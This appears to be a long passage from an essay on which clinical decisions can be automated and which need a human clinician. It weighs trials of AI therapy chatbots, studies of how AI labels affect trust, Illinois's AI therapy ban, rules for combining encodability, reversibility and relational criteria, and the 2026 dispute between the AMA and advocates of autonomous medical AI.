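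Other results are mixed. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression but not in anxiety. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports a trial where a chatbot did not help women with anxiety or depression around the time of birth. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, reports on a review that found a modest effect on depression, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI itself was responsible.

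Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy and poorly at adapting its techniques to the individual. If human warmth were the hardest part of therapy for a chatbot to provide, it should have done worst on empathy. Developers might be able to improve how chatbots adapt their techniques, so this weakness is not in itself evidence that therapy needs a human.

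These trials make it hard to argue that short-term relief from mild depression always requires a person, but they don't support the same conclusion for people who are very ill. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. It also warns that a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may reinforce delusions or thoughts of self-harm.

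### A trial with true and false labels

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports one of the few trials to compare human and AI support within the same treatment. The trial enrolled 263 Swedish adults, most of whom took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and face the situations they fear.

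Four groups received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. Therapists wrote it for two of the groups, and a language model drafted it for the other two. In each pair, the researchers told one group the true source and the other group the false one. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers could mislead them.

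Social anxiety fell with either kind of feedback, from about 40 points on a 68-point scale to the high 20s. At the end, people with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback, with a confidence interval from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The researchers had decided in advance that a disadvantage of up to 3.3 points would be acceptable. Because the interval extended past that limit, they could not conclude that AI feedback was good enough. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that anxiety decreased almost as much with AI, which fairly describes the estimate but omits its uncertainty. The trial stopped at little more than half its planned size, and only 96 of the 176 people who were due to get feedback completed the final questionnaire.

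People who received no feedback did about as well as those who did, and everyone who took the course did far better than the waiting list, by 13.6 points on average. The course itself may account for most of the improvement, with feedback from therapists or software adding little. If so, this course does not need a therapist's weekly message, but the trial does not show that software could replace a therapist in a treatment where the therapist does more.

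Even that conclusion is tentative, because only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, and those who gave up may have needed someone to encourage them to continue. Hlynsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which human guidance was slightly better than automated guidance at reducing symptoms and keeping people in treatment. A licensed psychologist also read every AI message before it was sent. The psychologist changed none of them, but the review gave participants a protection that an unsupervised chatbot would lack.

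### What the label changes

Before the trial began, 349 people rated how credible the treatment would be with feedback from a human and with feedback from an AI, based on descriptions that were otherwise the same. Credibility averaged 35.0 with a human and 30.0 with an AI, and 74% of people rated the human version higher.

Other experiments have found the same effect with identical texts. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. Participants rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label included AI, even alongside a doctor. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies in which an AI wrote replies to people's emotional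 experiences. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

So people value more than the words of a message. One explanation is prejudice against machines, which may fade as people get used to them. Another is that a kind message from a person, unlike the same message from software, is evidence that somebody took the trouble to think about the patient. If the second explanation is right, patients who prefer messages labelled as human are not making a mistake.

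If a clinic hid the software to get the better ratings, its patients would be agreeing to treatment on a false basis, and those who found out might stop believing the clinic about other things too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a report for the Council of Europe, Mittelstadt (2021) says AI systems that interact directly with patients should identify themselves. He is less sure whether clinicians must disclose every use of AI that patients don't see.

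The Swedish trial suggests that telling people their feedback comes from an AI may do less harm than the ratings imply. People who were told this ended up 0.7 points better than those told it came from a human, a difference well within chance. The label also didn't affect how they rated the alliance. But this was a weak test of belief. When asked afterwards who had written their feedback, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), people who had been told it was a human averaged only 46.5. Many evidently doubted what they were told, perhaps because they knew the researchers might mislead them.

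Patients' expectations can greatly affect how well treatment for social anxiety works. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study in which patients took the drug escitalopram. Among those who believed it was an active placebo, the response rate was less than a third of the rate among those who knew what they were taking. A service that discloses its use of AI should therefore check whether patients drop out or do worse after learning of it. It should also describe the arrangement accurately, and say that a psychologist checked a message drafted by software only if the psychologist read it.

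### Whether patients can trust a machine

The best-known argument for the moral claim is about trust. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that patients can rely on AI but can't trust it. His argument has four steps.

1. If software becomes more accurate than clinicians, they will have a duty to follow its judgement, so patients will in effect depend on the software.
2. Trusting someone is more than relying on them. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave for work at nine, but he does not trust her to do so.
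3. On most philosophical accounts, trust also requires that the other party has good will towards the person who trusts them, or is under an obligation to them. Software has no motives, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a missed diagnosis.
4. Patients who depend on software instead of clinicians may therefore lose relationships of trust, which are valuable in themselves because sick people are vulnerable.

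The second and third steps are plausible for present systems, but the first and last are weaker. A GP who accepts a radiologist's reading because the radiologist knows more does not lose the patient's trust. The patient can trust the GP to know whose judgement to follow and to notice when it doesn't fit. Hatherley himself accepts that AI would hardly affect trust if it remained a tool whose results a clinician interprets, like a stethoscope.

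The last step also needs the premise that patients should be able to trust whoever or whatever makes each decision. If that were true, the potassium machine would be a problem too. It seems enough for patients to have someone they can trust with their care as a whole. This is a good reason to make sure every patient has such a person, but not to involve that person in every decision.

Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, replies that people should trust the system around the AI. Developers, hospitals and regulators can be open about how the software works and accept responsibility when it fails. This answers the worry about blame, since a patient harmed by software would know who was responsible. But it does not provide good will, because a hospital can have a sound complaints procedure without anyone there caring how a particular patient is doing.

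In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), Hatherley also disputes the cardiologist Eric Topol's prediction that AI will take over routine work and give doctors more time with patients, making their relationships closer. Hatherley thinks AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication. Much depends on managers rather than developers. If software saves a doctor two hours a day, managers can lengthen appointments or add more, and only longer appointments would help in the way Topol hopes.

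Mittelstadt's Council of Europe report describes the "healing relationship" between clinician and patient as a defining feature of medicine. Patients are no less vulnerable when software treats them, but clinicians have professional duties to act in the patient's interest, and it is unclear whether the companies that make the software are bound by the same standards. Mittelstadt also worries that software may lead patients and clinicians to discuss health only in terms that a machine can measure. He expects little effect on the relationship if AI only complements clinicians, but finds the effect hard to predict if AI replaces much of their work.

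A hospital can ask who still has a duty to the individual patient after it automates a decision, and whether the patient can reach that person. For DERM's skin cancer patients, that person might be the GP who referred them. If there is no such person, Hatherley's worry applies in full.

### Patients with no clinician, or who prefer a machine

The moral claim is most convincing when a clinician is available, but many patients have no access to a therapist, and refusing them a chatbot does not change that. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer countries. Waiting times average more than three months.

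The pilot trial *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) divided 60 Afghan women into three groups. One was offered GPT-4, one was offered GPT-4 with instructions to be a supportive listener, and one was put on a waiting list. The trial was too small to establish much, but anxiety and depression fell more in women whose language was more similar to the chatbot's. This hints that feeling understood may help even when the listener is a program.

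A reasonable objection is that a health service may never hire the therapists it needs if it can point to a chatbot whenever someone complains about waiting times. This objection concerns what the service owes its patients in the long run, not whether a particular patient should use a chatbot tonight. A service can address both concerns by offering the chatbot while people wait and letting them keep their place in the queue.

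Some people would choose a machine over a human. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged and more willing to show sadness. At the start of the Swedish trial, 49% of participants preferred feedback from a human, 13% preferred an AI and 37% had no preference. All of them had volunteered for a study involving AI, so other patients may be less keen on AI.

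If patients are owed human attention, they can normally decline it, as they can decline a visit from a hospital chaplain. A service that insists on a person for everyone is then acting on something other than what patients are owed. Safety may be a good reason to insist when someone is suicidal or out of touch with reality, and the trials so far suggest that current chatbots need human backup in those cases.

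### What patients say they want

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in health care, but 73% wanted physicians to lead decisions, even if that made the decisions slightly less accurate.

Smaller studies help explain why. For *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), Frost, Aquino and colleagues held eight discussion groups with 47 Australians. Most participants welcomed AI as a source of information about their own health, but objected to letting it make decisions or replace conversations with a doctor. One imagined software judging a cancer too advanced to treat, and said, "I don't want that decision made by a machine." Another thought a doctor might learn from body language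 what a patient had left unsaid. The groups met in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and nearly nine in ten participants had a university degree.

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian hospital. Of these, 45% said they would accept AI tools in their own diagnosis, 45% were unsure and 10% said no. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, the most common serious concerns were losing human connection (52%) and who would be accountable for errors (48%). Similar concerns came up in interviews with 16 patients and 11 physicians. Patients wanted a doctor to be responsible, and they found an error by AI harder to accept than one by a physician.

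In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults who reported having the disorder. Many were happy for AI to track symptoms or help with paperwork, but they did not want it to replace their clinicians. In their experience, their clinicians noticed tone of voice, knew their history and offered empathy and reassurance.

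In this disorder, seeking reassurance can become a compulsion. Mokhtar and colleagues suggest that this could make people with the disorder prone to unhealthy use of AI. A chatbot will answer the same anxious question at any hour, for as long as someone keeps asking, while a therapist who knows the patient may decide not to answer it. Here the relationship seems to matter partly because the therapist can refuse, and a satisfaction survey probably wouldn't show this.

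What people do can also differ from what they say they want. Mokhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 499 US adults with mental health conditions, in which nearly half had used a chatbot for psychological support in the past year. Some may have had no other support, so using a chatbot does not prove that they preferred it.

Patients who say "I want a human" may want different things, and a health service can meet these wishes in different ways. A patient who wants someone to be accountable needs a named clinician who will answer for mistakes. One who fears that software will overlook something needs a person to examine them, or software that receives better information. Only a patient who wants company or comfort needs human contact for its own sake, and the person who comforts them need not make the clinical decision.

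### Laws against AI therapy

Some US states make this choice by law instead of leaving it to health services. *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) says that Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act almost unanimously, partly in response to news reports of chatbots giving harmful advice. The Act has applied since 1 August 2025. Nevada had already banned AI psychotherapy, according to *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*, although several accounts call the Illinois law the first of its kind.

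The Act lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for what the Act calls supplementary support. Supplementary support includes keeping records and analysing anonymised data, according to Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) explains that it expressly excludes therapeutic communication with clients. AI may not make therapeutic decisions either. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

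So in Illinois, a person must both make the decision and hold the conversation. A chatbot like Therabot could not treat patients there by itself. It is less clear how the Act would apply to the messages in the Swedish trial, which software drafted and a psychologist approved.

The Act seems to be more about professional standards than human connection. Its stated purpose, which levon003 (2025) quotes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, is to ensure that "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" deliver therapy. A legislature trying to protect human connection would probably not have exempted peer support and religious counselling, as the Act does, because both depend on that connection at least as much as therapy does.

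The ban also has limited reach. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* notes that people can still take their problems to a general chatbot, and that many do because therapists are scarce. The law could make some of these people less safe if it blocks a specialised program whose staff watch for emergencies and they turn instead to a general chatbot without such staff.

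Utah took a milder approach in 2025. It allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, so patients can decide how much that matters to them. This fits the labelling evidence better than a ban does.

Soon after Illinois acted, Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* predicted a conflict with the Trump administration, which opposes state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself can't overturn the Illinois Act. That would take a court ruling or a law passed by Congress.

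### Which part needs the person

A team can apply the relational criterion more precisely than these laws do by asking which part of each task needs a person, and whether that person must make the decision or only convey and discuss it.

To test whether care needs a human relationship, the team can imagine removing the clinician from one step at a time and say what the patient would lose. If the patient would have a worse outcome, the team is claiming that the relationship improves outcomes and should look for a trial, or run one. If the patient would lose something they are owed, the team should say what it is and check whether patients want it. If the only loss is information, such as a clue in the patient's tone of voice, the relational criterion does not apply.

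The answer to the second question depends on whether the conversation could change the decision. Nothing a patient says can change whether the cells in a biopsy are cancerous, so software could in principle make that diagnosis, provided it meets the other criteria, and a doctor could then break the news. But the choice between removing a small prostate tumour and watching it depends on how the patient feels about the risks. He may work this out only by talking, so whoever has that conversation is helping to make the decision.

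| Task | What the person is for | Does the person have to take the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient that a mole is harmless | Answering questions, if there are any | No, but the patient needs a way to reach someone |
| Telling a patient that a biopsy shows melanoma | Explaining, and noticing distress | No, a person can convey a finding that software made |
| Commenting on exercises in an online course for social anxiety | Keeping people going, and spotting danger | Probably not |
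| Choosing between surgery and watching for a prostate tumour | Helping the patient work out what he wants | Yes, together with the patient |
| Deciding whether to resuscitate a patient who can't speak | Interpreting earlier wishes and answering to the family | Yes, on present evidence |

The last row is the hardest, because the patient can no longer take part. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to make such decisions for them. Each considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, while research cited in the paper found that human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Six participants could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy.

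The comparison favours the software because participants had told the agent their preferences just before it answered, while a relative may have to rely on a conversation from ten years ago. Participants could also correct the agent, which an unconscious patient can't do. Some imagined it as an advocate that would remind doctors and relatives of the patient's wishes. Others were willing to let the agent act as their proxy if a human signed off on its decisions.

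Having a person sign off on a decision or discuss it with the patient adds little if that person can't get it changed. Suppose software decides that a patient should not have an operation, and a nurse has to tell him. If he mentions something that wasn't in the software's data, such as that he lives alone and can no longer climb his stairs, the nurse must be able to send the case back for another decision. Otherwise the decision is still automated, and the nurse only delivers it and faces the patient's anger.

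## Deciding when the criteria disagree

The three criteria can conflict on a single decision. An implanted defibrillator follows written rules, and its shock works without any human relationship, so encodability and the relational criterion both favour automation. But nobody can undo a shock, or the death that follows a missed one, so reversibility counts against automation. Safavi-Naini and colleagues do not explain which criterion should prevail.

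A hospital needs its own rule for combining the criteria. It could refuse to automate a decision that fails any criterion, weigh the criteria against each other, or apply them in a fixed order.

### Giving every criterion a veto

Under a veto rule, a person keeps the decision unless it passes all three criteria. This is easy to audit, and managers who are short of money can't use savings to excuse a failed criterion. The rule also fits parts of the paper, where the relational criterion already works as a veto, as does the proposed limit on chained programs, under which the most restrictive step sets the authority of the whole chain.

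The main objection is that the rule treats a human decision as the safe option. No person could decide in time whether the defibrillator should deliver a shock, so vetoing automation would amount to banning a device that saves lives.

If failing any one criterion vetoes automation, mistakes also accumulate across criteria. Suppose a team wrongly fails a suitable decision on each of three criteria 10% of the time, and these mistakes are independent. It would then block about 27% of the decisions it should have automated (1 − 0.9³). A fourth criterion would raise this to about 34%, so a veto rule with many criteria will look cautious mainly because it blocks so many decisions.

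### Weighing the criteria

A hospital could instead score each criterion and automate if the total is high enough. Several mild doubts can then together rule out automation, and high scores on two criteria can make up for a low score on the third. Doctors already weigh benefits against harms in this way when they choose a drug.

A high score for encodability shows only that software can do a task, so it can't offset harm to a patient. Weighing the three criteria against each other can also override a patient's need for a human relationship. If a hospital has an excellent script for telling patients bad news, and a nurse phones the next day to correct misunderstandings, the task could score well enough on encodability and reversibility for software to deliver the news, even if patients need to hear it from a person.

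The weights are also a problem, because nobody has measured what they should be. A hospital that chooses them after seeing the scores can pick the ones that give the answer it wants.

### Asking in a fixed order

If every "no" leads to augmentation, applying the criteria in order produces the same decisions as the veto, though the hospital may stop sooner. The order matters only if an answer can settle the case in favour of automation or change what the hospital asks next.

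One workable version starts with the relational criterion and uses reversibility to choose the form of oversight:

```
1. Does the aim of the care need a person for this step?
       yes: a person does it
2. Can software acquire the knowledge and receive the information it needs?
       no:  a person decides
3. Can people notice and undo an error in time?
       yes: automate
4. Would waiting for a person do more harm than it prevents?
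       yes: automate, and audit afterwards
       no:  a person approves first
```

This fits the reversibility criterion, which calls for more oversight but does not forbid automation. It also saves work, since nobody has to test software for a task that people should do anyway.

Two haematologists, Chen and Gale, propose a similar sequence for cancer treatment in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*. They advise oncologists to decide first which tasks not to delegate, such as telling patients about treatment decisions, then which tasks AI does better, and finally how it should report to them. The second step is about performance, so a program could take over checking whether staff follow a complex protocol simply because it checks more thoroughly than people do. Chen and Gale still want an oncologist to accept, change or reject every prescription.

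A fixed order gives too much weight to the early questions. If a hospital answers "yes" to the relational question because of a vague feeling that patients prefer people, it will never find out how much the software could have helped. This matters most for patients who have no clinician to turn to.

### Four decisions under the three rules

The rules are easiest to compare on real decisions. In the table below, 2 means a criterion supports automation, 1 means the answer is mixed, and 0 means the criterion counts against automation. Other people could reasonably choose different scores.

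| Decision | Encodability | Reversibility | Relational requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring a patient after retinopathy screening | 1: the grading scale is explicit, but seeing the signs is tacit | 1: the next yearly exam usually reveals a miss, if the patient attends | 2: none | 4 |
| Giving a shock from an implanted defibrillator | 2: the device follows set heart rates and times | 0: neither a shock nor a death can be undone | 2: none | 4 |
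| Telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis | 1: the facts are explicit, but noticing distress is tacit | 1: a doctor can correct a wrong fact but not a cruel conversation | 0: strong | 2 |
| Stopping life support | 0: the answer depends on the patient's values | 0: the patient dies | 0: strong | 0 |

If a hospital automates at 4 points out of 6, the rules give these results:

| Decision | Veto | Weighing | Fixed order | Current practice | Conflict with practice |
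|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy referral | Automate, unless a mixed answer counts as a failure | Automate | Automate | Some US clinics automate it | Only with a strict veto |
| Defibrillator shock | A person decides | Automate | Automate, then audit | The device decides | Veto |
| Cancer diagnosis | A person tells the patient | A person | A person | Usually a clinician, but some patients read it online first | All three, when the patient reads it first |
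| Stopping life support | A person decides | A person | A person | Clinicians decide, with the patient's family where possible | None |

The defibrillator is the only case where the rules clearly disagree. The evidence there favours automation, because the devices reduced deaths in a large trial despite delivering many inappropriate shocks.

For retinopathy, whether the veto applies depends on how strictly the hospital interprets each criterion. A strict interpretation could rule out automation because a patient can lose their sight if a case is missed, and because the skill of reading the photograph is partly tacit. A veto rule avoids arguments about how to weight the criteria, but replaces them with arguments about what counts as passing each one.

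Weighing the criteria gives the same answers as practice for the first two decisions, but with no margin. A small change in the weights would reverse both, and they affect many patients. If the hospital counted reversibility twice and still required two-thirds of the maximum, the threshold would be 5.3 points out of 8. Retinopathy referral would score 5 and the defibrillator would score 4, so both decisions would go back to people.

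The fixed order agrees with practice on the first two decisions and on life support. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the question about waiting is there to handle cases like the defibrillator. A hospital that asked about reversibility first and stopped at "no" would get that case wrong.

Even without AI, the way patients learn of a cancer diagnosis can conflict with all three rules. Since 2021, US regulations against withholding health information have often let patients open a pathology report online before a doctor calls. Some patients want this because waiting is hard too. The relational criterion is a better guide if patients can choose between reading the result now and hearing it from someone.

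All the rules leave the decision to stop life support with people. Software for this decision would also be hard to test, because the right answer depends on what the patient would have wanted and because a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore stop treatment, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct.

### What intensive care experts would automate

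In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked experts to choose levels of automation without giving them the three criteria, so the answers suggest what experts take into account. The researchers first identified six core tasks in intensive care, partly by observing staff during 30 morning shifts. They then surveyed 19 health data scientists from universities and industry in three rounds, showing them the group's answers after each round. They also interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses).

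The data scientists chose among four levels. At level 1, AI does not significantly help. At level 2, it helps a person who is always needed. At level 3, AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable. At level 4, it works without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong. The final answers were:

| Task | Preferred level | Agreement on the level | Experts who thought AI should be used |
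|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 73% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90% | 92% |
| Making a diagnosis | 2 | 90% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 0% |

These percentages probably come from fewer people than the study describes. Bienefeld and colleagues report 19 experts and no dropouts, but they describe two experts as 18.2% of the group and one as 9.1%, which fits 11 answers. If only 11 experts answered, one changed vote moved monitoring from 64% to 73%, past the 70% the researchers required for consensus.

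The experts' choices don't follow encodability. They wanted a person in charge of prescribing, even though it has some of the most explicit rules in medicine, such as lists of drugs that must not be combined. One explained that AI tools "don't take legal liability for the decisions". They gave monitoring the highest level of automation because people do it badly. Nobody can watch every vital sign all night, and one expert compared the task to weather forecasting, where computers handle many more measurements than a person can.

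The clinicians mostly agreed with the data scientists, but for different reasons. A nurse complained that existing AI monitoring created a "double effort", because staff had to watch both the patient and the software. She wanted automation only if it was good enough to run unsupervised. Nearly half the data scientists opposed using AI for diagnosis, some because of bias and others because they thought it would threaten doctors' professional identity. The clinicians did not share this worry about identity. All of them wanted help with diagnosis as long as they kept the final decision, and they were more concerned that software would treat every patient the same way.

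Both groups wanted to keep AI out of patient interaction even if it became technically capable. They considered empathy and human connection central to care, and several clinicians hoped that automating other work would give them more time to talk to patients. Their view is almost the same as the relational criterion. But the researchers did not ask any patients, and "interacting with patients" covers everything from asking about pain to telling a family that someone is dying, so people might well answer differently for different tasks. The study may also predate modern chatbots, since its ethics approvals date from 2019.

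The clinicians saw a use for AI in decisions about limiting treatment. One nurse thought that showing the likely prognosis and later quality of life could make these decisions more objective, and even more ethical, than relying on an ethics board that is mostly unsure of the outcome. The software would forecast the outcome, and people would still decide whether to limit treatment.

For levels 2 and 3, Bienefeld and colleagues require that clinicians be able to interpret the system's results, predict its behaviour and control it. If these conditions are not met and the system is less reliable than people, the paper advises either returning to level 1 or moving responsibility from the clinicians to someone else, such as the developer. If they are not met but the system is at least as reliable as people, it suggests considering full automation. A clinician who can't understand or control the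 system adds little by overseeing it, and shouldn't be blamed for its errors.

The paper's decision flowchart resembles a fixed order. It combines questions about reliability, interpretability and responsibility with a question about ethical or social concerns that staff should always ask. The paper describes the standard for full automation both as "near perfect" reliability and as human level or above. These two standards can differ widely. For example, a defibrillator that sometimes gives wrong shocks is not near perfect, but it is far better than waiting for someone to arrive.

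### What the public would delegate

Members of the public seem to care about performance too. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, suggest that people's willingness to delegate a task to AI depends on four factors:

- motivation: how much they enjoy the task, want to master it or value its result
- difficulty: the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes
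- risk: how likely failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone must answer for it
- trust: whether they think the AI is able to do the task, shares their values and can explain itself

Risk overlaps with reversibility, and social skill overlaps with the need for a human relationship. Motivation and trust in the machine's ability have no counterpart among the three criteria. Encodability has no close counterpart among the four factors.

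Lubars and Tan tested the framework with 100 tasks, from babysitting to jury service. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers in the United States, each about one task. Half the responses concerned tasks people would do themselves, and half tasks they would ask someone else, such as a doctor, to do. People chose a level of AI involvement from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI only), where 2 meant that a person leads and AI assists. No task averaged 3.5 or more.

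Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with delegation (0.59 for tasks done by someone else, or about 35% of the variation). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed more social skill or creativity (correlations of about −0.29). The harm a failure would do was barely correlated with delegation (−0.11, not significant after correction for the number of tests). This correlation should have been much stronger if people followed the reversibility criterion.

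The survey included three medical tasks for each of three illnesses. The average answers were:

| | Diagnosis | Planning treatment | Explaining both to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Depression | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Cancer | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

For every illness, people were least willing to delegate the explanation to AI. For cancer, they rated the AI's ability equally low on all three tasks, so distrust of its ability can't account for the difference. They thought explaining required much more social skill than diagnosing, which fits the idea that some tasks need a human relationship.

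But only about five people answered each question, so one person choosing the next level up would change an average by 0.2. People also disagreed with one another nearly as much as if they had answered at random. The survey is from 2019, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. If willingness to delegate depends mainly on trust in the machine's ability, that willingness has probably changed since. A hospital could use such a survey to identify which changes will need careful explanation, but not to decide which are safe.

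### What the criteria leave out

The three criteria omit how well the software performs, which both the experts and the public considered. A decision can meet all three and still be a poor candidate for automation, for example if the program often misreads the patient's record. It can also fail one criterion even though software does much better than whoever would otherwise make the decision.

The right comparison for an automated system is the care the patient would otherwise get, which could be from a specialist today, a tired junior doctor at three in the morning, or nobody. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026).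 An expert might choose each dose as well as the software does, but patients can't see an expert every few days.

Access can matter more than accuracy. Suppose 100 young people with diabetes have retinopathy, and only 22 of them complete an exam with a specialist, the rate in Wolf and colleagues' trial. Even a perfect specialist would find only those 22 cases, while a program that examines all 100 people with a sensitivity of 87% would find 87. The sensitivity comes from a different study of a different program, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a program that examined everyone would find more cases than the specialist at any sensitivity above 22%.

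The criteria also leave out accountability. Someone has to explain an error to the patient, compensate them and prevent it from happening again. The medical reference service epocrates notes that liability and regulation in the US assume a supervising human, and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. Hospitals may therefore keep a doctor mainly to sign off on decisions.

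Cost affects other patients as well. Two clinicians who spend the month approving prescriptions can't see patients in a clinic. Slightly less accurate software could therefore do more good overall, but only if the hospital spends the savings on care. A manager who proposes this trade should say where the money will go.

A combination of the other two rules can accommodate all this more easily than a veto rule can. The hospital first excludes from automation the tasks that need a person for relational reasons, after checking that patients have access to one. For the remaining tasks, it compares the likely patient outcomes and cost of each realistic option, such as software alone, software with approval and the present service. It also has to name who will answer for errors before it starts, because better performance can't make up for having nobody responsible.

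### The 2026 dispute over autonomous AI

American doctors argued about the same question in 2026, mostly without using the three criteria. In August, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which lists five responsibilities that should stay with physicians however technology develops: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and training the next generation.

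Under the framework, some of physicians' work will move to other staff, to patients or to technology, and physicians should help decide which tasks move. But they remain responsible for balancing risks and for making decisions that reflect a patient's circumstances and goals. One of the framework's better arguments is that if doctors stop practising independently, nobody will be left with the expertise to supervise the software.

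The AMA's formal policies are stricter. In June 2026 the AMA resolved that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the association also wants regulations requiring any use of AI in health care to be physician-led. These policies rule out automation whether or not a decision meets the criteria, and taken literally they would apply to retinopathy screening.

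The association has not always applied such a veto. The AMA's *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* calls the work on IDx-DR "pathbreaking", although that program makes its diagnosis without a doctor. This may be explained by a remark from the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, who doubted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that merely performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. But if every task that software takes over stops counting as medicine, the claim that physicians must lead medicine no longer rules out automating any task.

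Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser, published the opposing case in the journal JAMA that same month. He wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five kinds of thinking: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
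2. The gap will probably grow, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
4. Keeping a physician in the process will therefore make care worse.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real clinical work by 2030.

For the first step, Medical Economics describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another test, a Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians in the Microsoft test had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the result exaggerates the system's lead over a normal hospital team. But much stronger models have appeared since both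 tests.

The third step relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments. Emanuel illustrates the step in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) by imagining an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who caught every error but wrongly changed 0.2% of the correct decisions would do more harm than good.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to software that is nearly always right, and a diagnosis rate of 60% is far below that. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. That suggests the physicians added little, not that they made care worse. The argument also applies only to people who review or correct individual decisions. It is not a reason to drop later audits or to stop patients from reaching a doctor who can reopen a case.

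Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies still found physicians as good or better, and that models sometimes fail unpredictably when researchers try to trick them. The physician Sumant Ranji warns in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that better scores on separate steps of care do not always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The same objection applies to the AMA, which offers no trial showing that patients do better when a physician approves what good software decides.

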